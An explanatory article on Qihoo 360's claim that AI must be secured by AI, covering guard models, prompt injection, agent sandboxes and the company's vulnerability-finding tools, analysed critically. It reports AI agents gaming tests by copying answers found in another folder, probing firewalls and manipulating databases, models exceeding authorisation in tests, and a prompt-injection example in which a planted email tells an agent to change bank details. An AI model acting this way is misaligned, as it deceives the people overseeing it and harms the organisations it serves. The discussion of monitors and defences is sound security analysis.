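# "Using models to govern models" (以模制模): 360's argument that AI must be secured by AI

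## What does 360 claim, and how did the claim develop?

"Using models to govern models" (以模制模) is a slogan of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, also known as Qihoo 360. The company argues that AI is now too fast and unpredictable for conventional security, so securing it takes other AI built for the purpose. Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder, has made versions of this argument since 2023, at first without the slogan.

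360 made its name with free antivirus software. *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models* (Sun, 2024) reports that Zhou told a 2024 conference that advertising pays for the security business, and that the company had spent nearly 30 billion yuan on security research over a decade. Revenue for 2025 was 8.69 billion yuan, according to the technology site DoNews. The company also hunts for hacking groups backed by foreign governments. It counted 54 of them in 2024, and Zhou blames that work for the American sanctions on 360. In an October 2026 interview with the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体, *周鸿祎谈AI*), he said 360 had caught about 60 groups on the state's behalf. Both counts are 360's own. Zhou also sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's political advisory body.

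### Models, agents and the ways they fail

A large model is an AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, that is trained on very large amounts of data and can be used for many tasks. It works by probability, so some of its answers will be fluent but false, which is called hallucination. Zhou does not expect engineers to remove it. "A model without hallucinations wouldn't be intelligent," he said in an interview for Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025), because the same tendency lets a model propose new drug molecules. Prompt injection is a deliberate attack in which someone plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

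A large model connected to tools and permissions becomes an agent, which can act as well as answer. Zhou calls the model the brain and the agent the hands and feet. The reporter 古 (2025), in *2025上合组织论坛*, relayed Zhou's examples of an agent sending an important email by mistake or halting a production line because an attacker manipulated the model or the model hallucinated.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use. In a June 2026 speech, published by the portal Sina (新浪网) as *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), Zhou explained that an ordinary bug crashes the computer, while a vulnerability lets an attacker in. A person who opens a doctored Word file, for example, may hand control of the machine to whoever sent it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix yet exists. Zhou said that a good one can sell for millions of dollars on the black market, because finding it has taken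 rare skill and a lot of luck. He argued that this scarcity kept attackers and defenders in rough balance for thirty years, and that AI has now ended that balance.

### From a small monitoring model to a slogan

The claim began with the idea of one model monitoring another. Sina reported that Zhou, speaking at a computer-security conference on 13 October 2023, divided the risks of AI into short, medium and long term. The short-term risks lay in the large models themselves: network security, data security and the content they generate. In the medium term, he expected people to misuse the models, as fraudsters already did with faked faces and voices. The long-term risk was a more powerful AI that threatens human survival. To keep a large model's output safe, 360 proposed building a small specialised model to train and monitor the large one. Zhou also described a framework for agents that would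 both extend and constrain what a model can do.

Attackers moved to the front of the argument the following summer. Zhou held that AI must counter AI-enabled threats because traditional approaches are inadequate, according to Ma (2024), in *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models*, who interviewed him on 31 July 2024. He named two problems, the risks inside large models and the criminals who use them to write attack software and phishing sites. The benefits he listed were fairly modest: AI would help with sifting huge volumes of data, responding quickly, tracing attacks and making up for a shortage of experts. On the same day 360 announced that buyers of its standard products would get its security large model free. (A security large model is one trained on security data, such as malware samples and attack records.)

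By 9 March 2025 the position had a name, at least in English, "using AI to secure AI". Zhou told Global Times that traditional security products cannot deal with hallucination or unsafe content. He wanted security models to protect the underlying model, the agents, and the knowledge base (the internal documents that an organisation connects to its AI). He also asked for policies to support leading companies that sell "security plus AI", a description that fits 360.

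The Chinese slogan appeared on 29 May 2025, when Zhou called for 以模制模, "restraining models with models", at an AI forum in Tianjin between China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian political and security bloc. The report by 古 gives the phrase two meanings, and it has carried both since: that a large model for security solves the security problems of large models, and that AI upgrades digital defence in general.

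In 2026 the phrase became 以模治模 and spread quickly. On 2 September, Zhou put it at the core of a new system of automated attack and defence, alongside controls that let people audit, interrupt and block agents, according to *周鸿祎呼吁网安行业尽快形成AI漏洞发现、自动化防御和智能体安全体系* (2026) in the financial daily Securities Times (证券时报). Two weeks later he recommended it for China's Beidou satellite-navigation network, in a speech covered by 企业家杂志's *周鸿祎：网络安全防御必须从“人海战术”转向“自动驾驶* (2026). Because the phrase covers so much, it works more as a label for 360's whole AI-security business than as one technical thesis.

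### Two characters and a claim to be first

模 is short for "model", and 制 and 治 are both pronounced *zhì*, so 以模制模 and 以模治模 sound identical. 制 means to restrain or control, as in the old diplomatic formula 以夷制夷, "use barbarians to control barbarians". 治 means to govern, or to treat an illness, and it is the first character of 治理, "governance", the word Chinese officials use for AI policy. The headline of 财经网's *周鸿祎亮相全球公共安全合作论坛* (2026), about a speech to an international public-security forum, makes the link explicit by presenting 以模治模 as a new path for AI security governance. The technical proposal does not depend on which character is used, but the newer one, 治, suits an audience of officials better.

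The same article credits 360 with proposing 以模治模 first, but a notice on it marks it as company publicity. No earlier use of either phrase by anyone else has surfaced, though this is weak support for the claim because Chinese news archives are hard to search for an exact string of characters. The idea behind the phrase was already widely shared by then. 阿里云与中国信息通信研究院's *大模型安全研究报告* (2024) already treats the security of large models and their use for security as two separate dimensions. Alibaba's cloud company and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, worked on that report with more than thirty industry bodies. Others now use the formula too. An advertising-industry blue book of October 2026 recommends "governing AI with AI" (以AI治AI) for screening advertisements, as reported in 第一财经's *《AIGC时代互联网广告治理蓝皮书》发布，倡导“以AI治AI* (2026).

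### The argument in steps

Put together from Zhou's speeches and interviews, the case runs like this:

1. Attacks now run at machine speed, and attackers can copy a skilled AI hacker as often as they like.
2. Large models fail in ways that fixed rules do not catch.
3. Agents turn wrong answers into wrong actions.
4. Therefore only AI can keep up.

Zhou argued the point about speed most fully in the June 2026 speech, prompted by Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model line known for finding vulnerabilities. In his example, a software maker publishes a patch in the morning, an AI works backwards from it to the underlying flaw by noon, and by evening attackers are using that flaw against everyone who has not yet updated. This leaves defenders hours to respond instead of the weeks they once had. On copying, Zhou said that developers can distil an expert's experience into an agent, and that an agent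 with 60 or 70 per cent of the expert's skill is still dangerous if it can multiply without limit. In October he gave 钛媒体 a different version, in which an AI hacker scores 80 out of 100 and comes in a thousand copies. All of these figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

The premise about fixed rules is plausible in outline. Conventional tools largely look for things that someone has described in advance, such as the signature of a known virus or a forbidden address. A false sentence has no signature, and an injected instruction looks like ordinary language. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (中国信息通信研究院, 2026) offers some support from outside the company. It finds that AI risks take more varied forms than those of traditional network and data security, that testing for them is harder, and that traditional management fits them poorly. But CAICT's conclusion, that industry needs a systematic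 framework for action, does not imply that industry needs AI guards.

The argument is strongest for agents. *AI越界警示* (2026), a commentary from the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph republished on the Legal Daily's website (法治网), describes the same shift from "saying" to "doing". It adds that in CAICT's reproduction tests, some leading models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems under particular conditions.

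The conclusion is much stronger than the premises support. Machine-speed attacks call for automated defence, but plenty of automation is ordinary software. If an agent might act on a wrong answer, an obvious remedy is to give it fewer permissions or have a person approve the dangerous steps. Zhou's own advice on hallucination in 2025 was retrieval-augmented generation, which checks a model's output against professional databases and live online information. The premise about fixed rules supports using a security large model but also counts against it, because such a model can itself hallucinate or follow an injected instruction. The argument holds only if the security model fails less often than the model it monitors, or at least on different occasions, and that has to be tested.

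### Two claims, each in a weak and a strong form

The slogan combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that defenders need AI against attackers who have it. The second is that an organisation needs AI to secure the AI it runs itself, with one model checking another's inputs, outputs or actions. Success against outside attackers is little evidence that one model can reliably check another. 360 says that Tulongfeng, its system of agents for finding vulnerabilities, has found more than 10,000 of them. If so, that is a reason to use it for repairing software, but it doesn't show whether a 360 model would notice a customer's agent exceeding its authority.

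Each claim also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that AI helps with security, which few people in the field would dispute. Most of what Zhou said to Ma in 2024 about data, speed and scarce experts goes no further. Even in September 2026, when 360's AI security lab published a report on testing large models, the headline of the story by 雷 (2026), *大模型安全测评不能只凭 “聪不聪明*, suggested only that 以模治模 "may" defuse the risk of AI escaping control.

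The strong form of 360's claim is that only AI can secure AI. Zhou summed up his position in three statements in the October interview with 钛媒体: traditional security thinking no longer works, no shield is unbreakable and the enemy will get in, and only "another group of AI" can fight AI that is out of control. This is hard to reconcile with his position in June, when DoNews reported him as holding that people must still assess, correct and train agents, and clear up after their mistakes. Perhaps he means that AI does the fighting and people supervise, which would be a more defensible but weaker claim than the slogan.

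### Why Zhou thinks loss of control is certain

The strong form also relies on a claim from the October interview that humans are certain to lose control of AI. Zhou began with four facts. Large models have become agents that can press buttons and run production lines. AI such as Mythos finds vulnerabilities faster and better than people do, and cheaply. Developers are distilling hackers' experience into agents that write their own attack code and run nonstop. And AI has started to improve itself, which Zhou compared to a virus that evolves each time doctors find a new drug. He acknowledged that there is no mature method for self-improvement yet, and based this point on what OpenAI and Anthropic report about their internal work.

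All four concern how much damage AI could do. Zhou said they show destructive power, but he stopped short of calling them harm. His reason for expecting AI to go wrong is separate. Bad actors will misuse it and hallucination will produce random errors, but he thinks the most likely cause is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward when it completes a task. If the reward depends only on the result, cheating earns as much as doing the task honestly, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward. Zhou argued that an agent is useless without a goal, and that a strong enough goal overrides the moral instruction developers added to the model. He concluded that every large model today has some tendency to reach its goals by any means, and that this doesn't require consciousness.

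His evidence from inside 360 is anecdotal. He said that in the company's safety tests, an agent that found the answers in another folder on the disk would copy them. He also described agents on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, probing the firewall and trying to manipulate databases on an internal network.

The reward argument makes it likely that some agents, across enough tasks, will overstep, but it has no bearing on how bad the results will be. Zhou seems to accept this. He said that losing control of a pet mouse is different from losing control of a tiger, and he doubted that today's systems would cause a disaster. The claim that loss of control is "certain" therefore relies on a broad definition, which includes an agent copying its answers from the wrong folder.

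The commentary on 法治网, published two weeks after the interview, is more cautious about the same incidents. It argues that they do not yet prove AI is generally out of control, and that some happened in tests where the protections used in public products had been switched off. It agrees with Zhou that safety constraints have fallen behind capability.

Zhou's claim that agents will inevitably misbehave, even if true, directly supports only the need to contain them. He wants guards that can observe a company's agents, halt them, and shut down a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs, at any moment. A person or a simple script could shut down a sandbox just as well, so the case for using another model depends on whether it spots bad actions sooner and more reliably than the alternatives.

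## How does one model guard another, and how well does 360's version work?

A guard model checks another model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as harmful. In practice, it is one of several checks a request passes through. Suppose an employee asks a company's agent to read a supplier's email and update the supplier's bank details, but a fraudster has planted an instruction in the email.

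360's checks on text appear in *人工智能安全治理白皮书* (2025), a white paper on AI security governance that China Unicom wrote with Huawei, Baidu, 360 and others. A detection module labels the employee's message before the main model receives it. If the message crosses a "red line", the system refuses to answer. If it is only sensitive, the system passes it to a separate model built to give safe answers. Harmless messages go to the main model. The detection engine then checks the main model's answer and cuts the answer off if it finds a violation.

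The employee's message is harmless, so it goes through. The hostile text arrives later, when the agent opens the email, so a guard that reads only the user's messages will miss it. For this reason, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends putting defences at the most vulnerable points of an agent's workflow. In its case study of a research assistant, the test attacks enter with the user's input, but the defence comes later in the workflow, and another probe checks the final stage.

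If the agent obeys the planted instruction, it will try to change the bank details. Whether it succeeds depends on its permissions. The company may have given it no write access to payment records, or may require a person to approve the change. These limits work equally well whether an attacker has manipulated the agent or it has hallucinated. A log of the request, the answer and the attempted action lets staff work out what happened. 360's current product for governing agents combines monitoring, permission control, auditing and blocking, according to 360's own description in ITBear's *360安全大模型跻身国际AI安全评测全球第一梯队* (2026).

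### What current guard models do

Guard models predate 360's slogan. Meta introduced Llama Guard in 2023. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a more recent family from Alibaba, which labels each message safe, controversial or unsafe and names the type of harm. The types include violence, self-harm, leaks of personal data and politically sensitive topics. The models can also label an input as a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to override a model's instructions or training. An operator can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial messages as unsafe, or loose mode, which lets them through.

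One version of Qwen3Guard checks complete messages. Another checks the main model's answer piece by piece as it is generated, so it can stop a harmful reply partway, but it is somewhat less accurate. The models have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so running them on every request takes fairly little computing power. Alibaba Cloud's *Features*, a help page for the company's commercial guard, lists checks on inputs and outputs for banned content, sensitive content and prompt injection.

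The Qwen Team trained its guard on more than 1.19 million labelled examples. Doubling the proportion of safe examples made the guard pass borderline messages it had previously classified as unsafe. The team used this effect to train a strict version and a lenient one, then labelled the examples that the two classified differently as "controversial".

Developers can usually make any guard, including 360's, catch more attacks by letting it block more legitimate requests, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

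### 360's Large Model Guard

360 sells its guard as Large Model Guard (大模型卫士). Hu Zhenquan, president of the subsidiary 360 Digital Security Group, presented it in September 2025 as four agents (古, 2025, *360胡振泉:共建跨境AI安全生态,联合云南电信筑牢数字丝路防线*). One screens generated content, and another watches for agents that attackers have hijacked or that exceed their authority. The other two scan software for vulnerabilities and assess risks in advance. Hu was launching a service for cross-border business with China Telecom's Yunnan branch, and he called content safety the "lifeline" of that business. The guard is therefore meant to enforce Chinese content rules as well as stop attacks, so a single "safety" score could mix the two.

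360's product names are confusing, and it isn't clear how far they refer to the same software. The day after Hu's speech, 360 released a "large model security guardrail" in Nanning, according to GMT8Press' *Qihoo 360 collaborates with Guangxi to establish an institute for artificial intelligence* (2025). The white paper led by China Unicom calls 360's content guard Zhidun (智盾) and uses the name 大模型卫士 for a product of 360's competitor Qi An Xin.

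360's *Large Model Security White Paper* (大模型安全白皮书), which Hu released at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 8 November 2025, describes two kinds of protection. According to 古 (2025), in *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网*, Hu compared the first, Large Model Guard, to a bodyguard. It sits outside a model and responds to risks as they arise. The second, which Hu compared to built-in armour, puts security functions inside the knowledge base, the platform on which a customer builds and runs agents, and the software through which staff use them. Fan (2025), in *Security of large models crucial to bolster AI application*, named government, finance and manufacturing as intended users.

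A customer can add an external guard to a model that someone else built, and 360 can update the guard without retraining that model. But the guard may have access to little beyond the text it checks. A platform can also check who is asking, which documents that person is allowed to open and what the agent has already done. For example, the bank-details request looks harmless until the platform traces the new account number to an unverified email. The drawback is that the customer has to run its agents on a platform with these controls, which here means buying more from 360.

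The evaluation report that 360's AI security lab published in September 2026 adds testing before launch. 雷 reported that Large Model Guard acts as an "examiner" (考官) that looks for risks before a model goes live and as a "gatekeeper" (门卫) that blocks attacks afterwards. The lab argued against giving every model the same test, since a hospital and a bank face different dangers. It also wanted customers to keep testing, repairing and retesting, because a model's version, prompts, knowledge base and tools keep changing. This advice is sensible and applies to the guard as well, because a score may not hold after an update to either model.

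Testing a model can also involve a second model. *DeepSight* (2026) describes an open safety-testing toolkit that sends prompts to the model under test and can grade its answers with either a fixed rule or ProGuard, a specialised model trained on 87,000 safety pairs. 360's testing tools, at least in 2025, also included a good deal of conventional scanning. The white paper led by China Unicom describes a platform called Zhijian (智鉴) that recognises AI services and components and compares them with a library of more than 500 known vulnerabilities. This is useful, but Zhou considers this kind of matching against a list outdated.

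### Pan Jianfeng's three layers

Pan Jianfeng, 360's chief scientist, gave the fullest public description of the design at a Huawei Cloud conference in June 2026. 紫牛新闻's *大模型出现幻觉怎么办？360首提智能体安全治理方案* (2026) summarised his three layers as managing intent, correcting cognition and controlling behaviour. Pan uses several layers because, when agents work together, one agent's error becomes the next agent's input and can grow. A check on the first request cannot catch an error that arises later.

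The intent layer, the part that 360 itself labels 以模治模, is a model trained to recognise malicious requests. The company continually collects new malicious samples and uses them to retrain the model, much as antivirus companies collect new viruses, except that a trained model may also recognise a rewording of an attack it has seen. The account in 紫牛新闻 includes no results on how well the model handles new kinds of attack.

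360 corrects the language model's cognition with what it calls a "world cognition model" (世界认知模型, or WCM). The WCM represents the part of the world relevant to a task as structured data and logic, and its predictions constrain the language model's reasoning. As a hypothetical example, a factory's WCM might store the rule that a pump cannot run while its valve is shut, and reject any plan that breaks it. 360 has given few details, so the WCM may be a trained model, a database with rules, or some of each. 紫牛新闻 quotes hallucination rates of 22% to 94% for mainstream models in specialist fields, from Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, but doesn't say how much the WCM reduces them.

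To control agents' behaviour, 360's system runs each agent in its own sandbox, uses an analysis engine to look for abnormal actions, and can automatically roll back to an earlier state. The sandbox and the rollback are ordinary restrictions. Rollback can restore a deleted file, but it cannot recall an email or undo the leak of a password. Sandboxes are software and have flaws of their own. 360漏洞研究院, the company's vulnerability research institute, worked with Tsinghua University on agent security and reported more than 20 vulnerabilities in open-source agent projects. Their report treats the sandbox boundary as one of three main areas of risk.

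| Part of 360's design | What it does | Model or ordinary restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition | Flags malicious requests | Model |
| Safe-answer model | Replies to sensitive questions | Model |
| World cognition model | Constrains reasoning to limit hallucination | Unclear from 360's description |
| Behaviour analysis | Looks for abnormal actions | Unclear from 360's description |
| Permissions and sandbox | Limit what an agent can reach | Ordinary restriction |
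| Rollback and logs | Undo some damage and record events | Ordinary restriction |

So only part of the design is one model governing another. The ordinary restrictions also do the most to limit the damage when an agent goes wrong, because they still apply even if every model in the system makes a mistake.

### From 82% to 94%

Pan's main figure is for the intent layer. 360 says that in its tests, intent recognition raised the "safety level" (安全水位) of DeepSeek R1 and other mainstream models from 82% to 94%. R1 is an open model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

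360 does not appear to have published the test set, the definition of the safety level or the false-alarm rate. The most natural reading is that the level is the share of malicious requests that the system handles safely. If so, failures fall from 18% to 6%, which means the guard catches two thirds of the attacks that the model alone would have let through.

If a service receives a million requests and 1,000 are malicious, 180 of the malicious requests succeed without the guard and 60 succeed with it. The guard therefore prevents 120 failures. If it also wrongly blocked 1% of the 999,000 legitimate requests, an illustrative rate that does not come from 360, it would block 9,990 of them, or about 83 for every failure it prevents. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would block about eight for every failure prevented.

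Whether that is worth it depends on how harmful a failure would be. A bank might accept annoying 83 customers to prevent one fraudulent transfer, but a shop's chatbot probably should not block 83 questions to prevent one rude answer. 360's system can make false alarms less disruptive by sending a doubtful question to the safe-answer model instead of refusing it, though the user may then get a less useful reply.

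The remaining 6% also matters more than it seems, because attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need four tries for better-than-even odds against the unguarded model and twelve against the guarded one. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from refusals and an operator can suspend an account. Still, a guard at this level only slows a persistent attacker.

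All of this depends on what "safety level" means. If 360's test mixed malicious and harmless requests and counted correct decisions on both, the figures would not show how many attacks the guard catches. It would also help to know who graded the answers, and particularly whether it was another 360 model.

The choice of R1 probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be with a safer model. R1 was about 17 months old when Pan spoke and was known to be weak on safety. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists earlier tests by a Cisco division, Enkrypt AI and others that found serious flaws in it. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. However, a safeguard rejected 44.8% of the test inputs, apparently before they reached o3-mini, so part of that gap may reflect the safeguard rather than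 the model. This offers some independent support for putting a filter in front of a model.

360 does not specify which version of R1 scored 82%. DeepSeek runs its own risk-control system around R1 in its official service, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, tests R1 both with and without it. If 360 tested the bare model, the result shows that its guard is better than no guard, but not whether it is better than DeepSeek's, which a customer choosing between products would want to know.

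### How other guards score

Published tests of guard models mostly report an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Both must be high for a guard to score well, and a perfect score is 100.

The largest Qwen3Guard model averaged 90.0 on seven English tests of user prompts, ahead of 87.0 for its nearest rival, PolyGuard, and 75.9 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. But for each test, the Qwen Team used the score from whichever mode, strict or loose, did better. If either mode is used for all seven tests, the model's published scores average about 86, slightly behind PolyGuard. The model scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode on ToxicChat, but 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode on Aegis. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing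 which test its own traffic resembles.

Guards are generally worse at judging a model's answers than at judging prompts, and some do even worse in Chinese. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares guards on checking responses, and the best Qwen3Guard result for Chinese is 78.5. If precision and recall were equal, that score would mean that the guard misses about a fifth of harmful answers and that about a fifth of its alarms are false. Llama Guard 4 falls from 66.4 in English to 56.0 in Chinese.

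None of these scores can be compared directly with 360's 94%, which describes a model and its guard together. F1 also changes with the proportion of harmful messages in the test. Suppose a guard flags 94% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. It would score about 96 on a test with equal numbers of each, but about 16 on the million requests in the example above, because false alarms would far outnumber real attacks. Developers of guards therefore need to publish the rates of missed attacks and false alarms separately, and Alibaba's averages don't do that either. But Alibaba has released its models under an open licence and named its test sets, so outsiders can measure both rates themselves.

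In June 2026 a committee of the China Computer Industry Association gave 360 its top grade in two categories, testing the security of AI services and building it, according to ITBear's *360通过国家级AI安全双项最高等级评定* (2026). Thirteen companies received certificates in that round. The grades concern 360's ability to do this work, and they do not confirm the 94% figure or give a false-alarm rate for Large Model Guard.

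## Can 360's AI find and stop attacks as Zhou says?

Zhou's claim that defenders need AI gained urgency in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic previewed its Mythos model. Anthropic said Mythos had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems, web browsers and other software, according to a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne as *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16. 李 (2026), in *让Agent挖漏洞*, traces both examples to a 244-page technical document from Anthropic.

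Zhou used the same examples on 24 June, when he told the ISC.AI security conference in Beijing that China must have its own Mythos. He argued that AI would make vulnerabilities plentiful, and cheap and quick to find. According to the transcript on 新浪网, he put the computing cost of finding a valuable one at under $1,000 and said that Mythos had made discovery 100 times faster and 1,000 times cheaper. He attributed the dollar figure to unnamed estimates. He gave no source for the multiples, which are best read as rhetoric.

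### Why Zhou wants a Chinese Mythos

Zhou's main fear is what he calls "one-way transparency". He said China had already suffered it once, when foreign hacking groups hid in its networks. Now American organisations can use Mythos to look for flaws in the software China runs, while Chinese companies cannot use it even to check their own software.

The complaint refers to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their defences. Shen (2026) reported in *Mutually assured disruption?* that more than 40 organisations got access in April and that Zhou said China had been left out. Zhou said the programme later grew to more than 200 organisations in 15 countries, and 李 also gives a total of more than 200 by May.

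Zhou's account of the American export restriction is broadly right, but his explanation for the restriction is speculative. He said Washington had barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version with safeguards for general use. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Quartz also reported that both models went offline for all users, but Reuters described an order covering only exports of the less powerful model. According to Quartz, the government said it was concerned about a possible jailbreak. Zhou treated this as a pretext and said the United States wanted an absolute monopoly on the capability.

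Access to Fable returned on 1 July, a week after the speech, according to the legal site Lawfare. That fits a short dispute over safeguards better than a plan to keep Fable from the rest of the world. But Zhou's practical point doesn't depend on the motive. A Chinese company that relies on an American model can lose access overnight, and Chinese companies never had access to Mythos.

### How Tulongfeng looks for vulnerabilities

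At the conference, Zhou presented two systems named after the sword and sabre in a famous martial-arts novel. Tulongfeng (图龙锋) finds vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen (仪天阵) detects and responds to attacks.

Tulongfeng is a group of agents that divide up the work, and 李 describes how they proceed. They first model the threats to a piece of software, working out who might attack it and where, and then select the riskiest parts of the code. In a program that opens documents, for example, the code that reads files from strangers is riskier than the code that draws the menus. Next they trace data from one file to another within the program, because hostile data may enter far from the point where it does harm. When they find a possible flaw, the system builds an isolated test environment and checks whether the flaw is real. Afterwards the agents review how the job went to improve the next one.

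This approach produces fewer results than a blanket search, but 360 says each one is confirmed. The test is probably the most valuable step, because running the software exposes hallucinated flaws without relying on a second model's opinion. But a successful test doesn't show that a flaw is new or serious, or that an attacker could reach it in customers' actual setups.

### Why 360 relies on a harness

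360 built Tulongfeng this way partly because it had no model as strong as Mythos. Zhou told the conference that Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind in basic capability, and that China could not wait for them to catch up before looking for vulnerabilities. He did not say how he measured the gap.

Zhou's answer is the harness, the software around a model that supplies its context, tools, knowledge and workflow. He reckons a model that scores 80 alone can perform at 90 inside a good harness. He compared the American approach to raising a genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team.

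The reasoning is sound but limited. A weaker model with the right tools and a way to test its guesses may well find flaws that a stronger model misses when it only reads the code. But if 100 represents the best American model, 360 closes only half the gap by Zhou's own scores. Anthropic can also build a harness, which would remove any advantage that comes from the harness alone.

360's security data would be harder to copy. The company says it has reported 250,000 vulnerabilities to regulators and holds 38 billion attack samples and more than 6 billion malicious samples. According to 李, 360 uses some of this material to train a security large model, distils some into agents, and packages some as "skills", ready-made expertise that an agent can call on. The data could help a great deal with flaws that resemble old ones, but the amount of data doesn't indicate how much it helps. 360 could measure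 this by running Tulongfeng on the same software with and without the data, though it does not appear to have published such a test.

360's AI Security Research Institute was more measured than Zhou in a report released the day before the conference. It concluded that neither route was simply right or wrong, since relying on a strong model gives wider coverage, while a system of agents goes deeper into particular settings and can carry a finding through to a repair. The institute judged a system by whether it could discover, verify and explain a flaw in real software and get it fixed or blocked, a standard that few of 360's published figures meet.

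### What the vulnerability counts mean

360's launch announcement, 财经网's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业，“旧药方”失灵，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos应对新风险* (2026), gave Tulongfeng's total as 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which regulators had confirmed 105. On 2 September Zhou raised the total to more than 10,000, with 212 "authoritatively verified", according to 中金在线's *网络空间安全论坛开幕，周鸿祎亮出360"倚天屠龙"最新实战数据* (2026). 财经网 published the same text as *网络空间安全（天津）论坛，周鸿祎亮出360"倚天屠龙"最新实战数据* (2026), with a notice marking it as company publicity. All the counts below come from 360, including those that others are supposed to have confirmed.

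| Software covered | Vulnerabilities found | Confirmed outside 360 |
|---|---|---|
| All targets, June 2026 | 3,432 | 105, by regulators |
| All targets, September 2026 | More than 10,000 | 212, by bodies 360 did not name |
| OpenClaw and ten derivatives | 23, of which 12 high severity or above | No figure given |
| Flowise | 13 | 12, by the project (5 fixed) |

These figures don't show how often Tulongfeng is right. Regulators had confirmed 105 of its 3,432 findings by June, or about 3%, but the other 3,327 are not known to be false. Some may have been waiting in a queue, and 360 may have sent others straight to the software's makers or not yet reported them to anyone. Calculating an accuracy rate would require a verdict on every finding, or on a random sample of them.

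But the low share doesn't support 360's claim either. If the company's account of what regulators confirmed is accurate, at least 105 of the vulnerabilities it reported in June were real, and the true number could be anywhere up to 3,432. The September figures don't narrow the range much, because the number verified rose by 107 while the number found rose by at least 6,500. It is also unclear from 360's wording whether the new total includes the vulnerabilities it found before the launch, and "authoritatively verified" may be a looser test than confirmation by regulators.

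Reports also differ on severity. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) describes all 105 as high-risk. In its own announcement, 360 claims only that the national vulnerability database rated "several" of Tulongfeng's finds high-risk, and the announcement is the better guide to what 360 meant.

The most informative result is also the smallest, and it comes from Flowise, an open-source platform for building AI applications. Flowise's maintainers, who had their own reasons to reject false reports, confirmed 12 of the 13 flaws 360 sent them, or 92%. These 13 are not a random sample of Tulongfeng's work, because 360 chose which project to write about. Even if they were, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. Still, this is decent evidence that the system can find real flaws in at least one kind of software.

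The OpenClaw figures are harder to interpret. 360's institute says it confirmed 23 independent flaws across OpenClaw and ten products derived from it. It also warns that derivatives can inherit flaws from the original, so one mistake in OpenClaw copied into all ten could count as one vulnerability or eleven. The word "independent" suggests that 360 avoided double-counting here, but the company has not explained how it counted the 10,000.

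Zhou's most striking examples are three flaws that he said Tulongfeng found in Microsoft software: one that had been in the Windows kernel for five years, one in Office for eight and one in Excel for ten. He said Microsoft had officially recognised them. Neither the launch announcement nor the September update gives their CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. With those numbers, anyone could check how severe each flaw was and whom Microsoft credited. That would confirm that the flaws were real, but not how much of the work was done by Tulongfeng and how much by 360's human experts.

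### Is Tulongfeng equal to Mythos?

Zhou said in June that Tulongfeng had "Mythos-equivalent capabilities", and 360 repeated the claim in September. CBINEWS added that Tulongfeng had surpassed Mythos in some respects, without specifying which.

A fair comparison would give both systems the same software, time and computing budget. Neither should have seen the answers in training. Outside experts would count the distinct flaws each one found, rate their severity and record the false reports. They would also need to know how much people helped each system. 360 has published no comparison of this kind, and it has not made clear whether it means April's Mythos Preview or the later Mythos 5.

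According to 李, Zhou's reason was that Tulongfeng can find the three mainstream types of vulnerability. But two systems can both find all three types without being equally good at it.

The two systems' similar vulnerability totals make the claim sound more plausible than it is. 李 reports that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by May, and 360 had passed that number by September. But the Mythos total counts only vulnerabilities rated high or critical, while 360's includes every level of severity. The two systems also searched different software.

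Outside observers have mostly not endorsed the claim. Reuters said it could not independently verify 360's figures. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* concluded that nobody could verify Zhou's claims without independent tests and benchmarks like those OpenAI and Anthropic provide. It also quoted Jie Tang, a Tsinghua University professor and the founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, who estimated that a Chinese model in the Mythos class would arrive before the first quarter of 2027. Tang's forecast doesn't contradict Zhou's claim, which was about a model with a harness, but it implies that no Chinese model alone had reached that level by June.

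No independent security researcher appears to have published a test of Tulongfeng, and few could run one. 360 is giving first access to Chinese hardware and software suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure, through an alliance it calls the Shield of Rock (磐石之盾). The first members include the operating-system makers Kylin and UnionTech and the chipmakers Phytium and Hygon. The Gartner analysts Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026), in *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险*, warned that technology chiefs in China therefore face "double exclusion", presumably because most of them can use neither Mythos nor 360's answer to it.

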